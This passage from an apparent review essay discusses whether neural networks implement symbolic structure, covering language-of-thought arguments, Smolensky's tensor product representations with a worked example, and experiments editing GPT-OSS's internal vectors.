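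Griffiths and colleagues think that symbolic systems describe human thought at the computational level, while networks may describe it better at the algorithmic level. Their reason is that all the networks they discuss learned from data that symbolic systems generated, such as language, computer code and mathematics. A network trained on such data learns to approximate the rules of English or arithmetic, so those rules explain much of what it does, even if no step inside it applies a rule. People also grow up surrounded by symbolic systems. When someone reasons logically, logic may describe the problem well while the person's brain approximates the solution by other means.

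A defender of the classical view could object that people produced those data, so if networks owe their abilities to regularities in human language and code, something in people must have created those regularities. Griffiths and colleagues attribute the regularities to the problems that people have to solve. Experiments on networks trained on human data can't show whether the regularities come from those problems or from symbols in people's heads.

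### A language of thought without language

Some defenders of symbols don't rely on the three features. *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) argues that many parts of the mind use a language of thought, but deliberately draws little on language, systematicity or productivity. The evidence comes from vision, infants, animals and people's automatic judgements, so networks that write fluently don't directly undermine it.

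Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list six properties that tend to occur together in a language of thought. Representations have discrete parts that keep their identity whatever role they fill. Predicates apply to arguments, as "smokes" applies to John. The representations also include logical operators such as "not" and "or", are available for automatic inference, and have content abstract enough to stand for bottles in general without specifying a shape. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that the mind may also contain images, associations and systems like deep networks.

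In *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum reply to Griffiths, Kumar and McCoy, who had accused them of confusing Marr's levels. They agree that a successful symbolic model of a task doesn't prove that people use symbols. But they argue that some of their cases, such as object files, the visual system's records of the things it is tracking, are evidence about the representations people use, which belong to the algorithmic level. People who hold several objects in memory sometimes attach a feature, such as whether a book is open or closed, to the wrong object, and they forget features one at a time. This is hard to explain if the mind stores each object as an indivisible picture, and easier if it lists the features as separate parts. To counter this evidence, a network would have to reproduce the errors and reaction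 times in those experiments.

*Properties of LoTs*, a 2023 commentary by McGrath, Russin and colleagues at Brown, including Pavlick, distinguishes two readings of the six properties. If the properties are constitutive, having them is all there is to having a language of thought, so a network with all six has one. If they are diagnostic, they are signs of some underlying mechanism, as footprints are signs of a bear. A network might then produce them by a different mechanism and so offer a real alternative to a language of thought. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues replied that they were unsure but took the diagnostic reading as their working hypothesis. They accepted that, on this reading, a deep network could resemble a language of thought without being one.

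### "Mere implementation"

Fodor and Pylyshyn held that any network that behaved systematically would merely have implemented a classical symbol system. This is true by design of hybrid systems, in which engineers attach a symbolic program to a network. Russin and colleagues object that, for other networks, the argument goes from the claim that they could be implementing symbols to the claim that they must be. A language model may have learned to implement symbols, but its success alone doesn't prove that it has.

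Defining a symbol system as anything that behaves systematically would make the claim certain, but Russin and colleagues think the classical theory would then lose its value. Cognitive psychology replaced behaviourism because it offered explanations of behaviour based on mechanisms that researchers could identify separately from the behaviour. If "symbol system" only names a pattern of behaviour, it can't explain that pattern.

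The philosopher David Chalmers found another problem in 1993. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that networks can't guarantee systematicity relies on basic features that all networks share, including networks that implement symbol systems, and they never explained why those networks are exempt. Taken literally, the argument would prove that a classical system loses its systematicity when someone builds it out of a network, which nobody believes. Researchers therefore have to look for symbols inside successful networks, which requires knowing what a symbol structure would look like in a vector.

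### Storing a list in a vector

Smolensky proposed an answer in 1990, the tensor product representation. It treats any structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as a position in a list. For the list "cat, dog", suppose that the vector for cat is (1, 2) and the one for dog is (3, 1). The role "first" is (1, 1) and the role "second" is (1, −1). The tensor product, ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, which gives a small grid. The representation of the list is the sum of the grids:

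| | cat ⊗ first | dog ⊗ second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4, −2 |
| Row 2 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |

Adding the word vectors alone would give (4, 3) for both "cat, dog" and "dog, cat". With roles, "dog, cat" gives a different grid, with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1). The words are also recoverable. To find the first word, multiply the two numbers in each row by ½ and add them:

*row 1: ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1*
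*row 2: ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2*

The result is (1, 2), the vector for cat. Using ½ and −½ instead gives (3, 1), the vector for dog. The first pair of weights works because (½, ½) has a dot product of 1 with the role "first" and 0 with the role "second", which removes dog from the result. Weights like these exist for every role as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks arrive at this format without anyone building it in. Smolensky was one of the researchers. They allowed for a linear transformation, which stretches, rotates and shifts the grid into a vector of the network's size:

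*network's vector ≈ W × (sum of filler ⊗ role) + b*

The researchers chose the fillers and roles themselves, then fitted the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* so that the formula's output was as close as possible to the network's own vectors. They then replaced the network's vectors with the formula's and let the network finish the task.

### Moving an adjective inside GPT-OSS

The most extensive test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of the prompt at every layer. With replacements built from the best set of roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's on every task. These roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and each word's vector encoded that word and all earlier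 ones. Replacements that treated the words as an unordered set gave lower accuracy.

The researchers also edited the model's own vectors. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective this way worked 98% of the time, and the average across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. Editing only the vectors at the changed word worked nearly as well for replacing a word, but much less well for moving one. The model therefore spreads information about structure across several words.

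A formula could pass these tests by memorising a separate code for every pairing of word and role, which would not be compositional. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairings out when they fitted the formula. If the network had only separate codes, the formula would have to guess where unfamiliar words belonged, and would place *n* of them correctly 1 time in *n*! (1 in 6 for three words). The formula beat this baseline for almost every network, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

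This is better evidence than a successful probe, because the edits changed what the model did. The formula is also far less flexible than the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues showed could match any algorithm to a network. On small networks that copied or rearranged letters, the formula did worse with 729 roles based on neighbouring letters than with 21 based on position, so extra parameters did not guarantee success. Still, the researchers had to propose the roles, and they used short prompts with a known structure. Their results describe the format of the vectors but not the steps a network takes to build them.

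They also don't explain why networks with this format so often fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop compositional vectors only for combinations in its training data. This would be another case of structured representations without systematic behaviour.

### Whether a sum has parts

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues would not accept a tensor product as a symbol structure. They had already argued that it simulates compositionality without preserving the identity of the original elements. In the grid for "cat, dog", the 4 in the corner comes from adding a 1 from cat to a 3 from dog, and no part of the grid belongs to cat alone. But deleting "square" from the written phrase "a pink square object" leaves the other words untouched.

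Smolensky's side can answer that subtracting "cat ⊗ first" removes cat and leaves dog unchanged, and that the edits to GPT-OSS did much the same with real words. The dispute then is whether symbols must be separate pieces of the representation or only need to be separable by a simple operation. If they must be separate pieces, even a perfect tensor product would not implement a language of thought. McCoy and colleagues take the second view, under which GPT-OSS has symbolic structure, and conclude that networks give no reason to eliminate symbols.

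McCoy and colleagues also reject exact implementation. Their edits worked often but not always, and they found further evidence in seven language models. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from a model's vector for the full stop at its end. With GPT-OSS's own vectors from a middle layer, the decoder reconstructed 71% of complex sentences perfectly. With the formula's approximations of those vectors, it reconstructed 96%, even though they had trained it only on the originals. They infer that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of a symbol structure and that the formula produces a clean one.

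Neither result proves limitivism. Edits could fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles, even if the network's own symbols were exact. The decoder might do better with the formula simply because the formula receives each sentence's correct words and positions as input, whereas the model's vector may have lost some of them by the end of the sentence.

Zhang and McCoy (2026) found in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that, for simple sentences with a subject, verb and object, the formula explained more than 60% of the variation in the vectors of three language models, and more than 90% in models designed to produce sentence vectors. Probes they built directly from the formula largely matched the accuracy of trained ones. A successful probe is therefore compatible with a tensor product, but it can't show what the part of the vector outside the formula does.

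### A special case of association

Pavlick offered a different middle position in her 2025 keynote. She treated association as primary and symbolic compositionality as a special case of it, whereas limitivists hold that a network approximates a symbol system.

This fits the finding that one language model reached some answers through a visible intermediate step and others directly. On Pavlick's account the direct answers are the ordinary case, though a limitivist could call them shortcuts that a better network would abandon. Her claim is harder to test than McCoy and colleagues' formula, because it doesn't specify when association should turn into symbolic processing. Khandelwal and Pavlick's evidence suggests one condition, that training has not already tied the input closely to the final answer.

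### What would separate the positions

A suitable experiment would split a network's vectors into the part that a symbolic formula reproduces and the remainder, then remove each in turn. If the network implements symbols exactly, the formula should hold for any filler in any role, and removing the remainder should not change the network's performance on the task, including which questions it gets wrong. If eliminativists are right, the formula should fail on messier material than short prompts, and the network should keep its abilities without the part that the formula reproduces. Limitivists should expect the network to keep most of its abilities without the remainder but to make different mistakes. They should also expect the remainder to matter less in larger or longer-trained networks, although McCoy and colleagues leave open which kind of growth is relevant.

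The mistakes matter because a formula that matched GPT-OSS's 76% score on its logic problems might fail on different problems. Some earlier results are already evidence against exact implementation. The vision models that compared colours could handle invented colour codes only if these resembled real ones, whereas a symbolic test for equality would work on any pair of symbols. BERT's preference for common verb forms is more ambiguous evidence, but researchers could check whether it disappears when the remainder is removed.

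Nobody can divide up a person's brain activity in this way. For people, Griffiths and colleagues recommend using tasks unlike anything in a language model's training data and comparing errors, reaction times and what people can put into words, as well as accuracy. They also call for training networks on the amount and kind of experience children have. Networks trained on child-sized data don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. If one acquired them without large amounts of code or formal language, it would weaken the case that people need inborn symbols.
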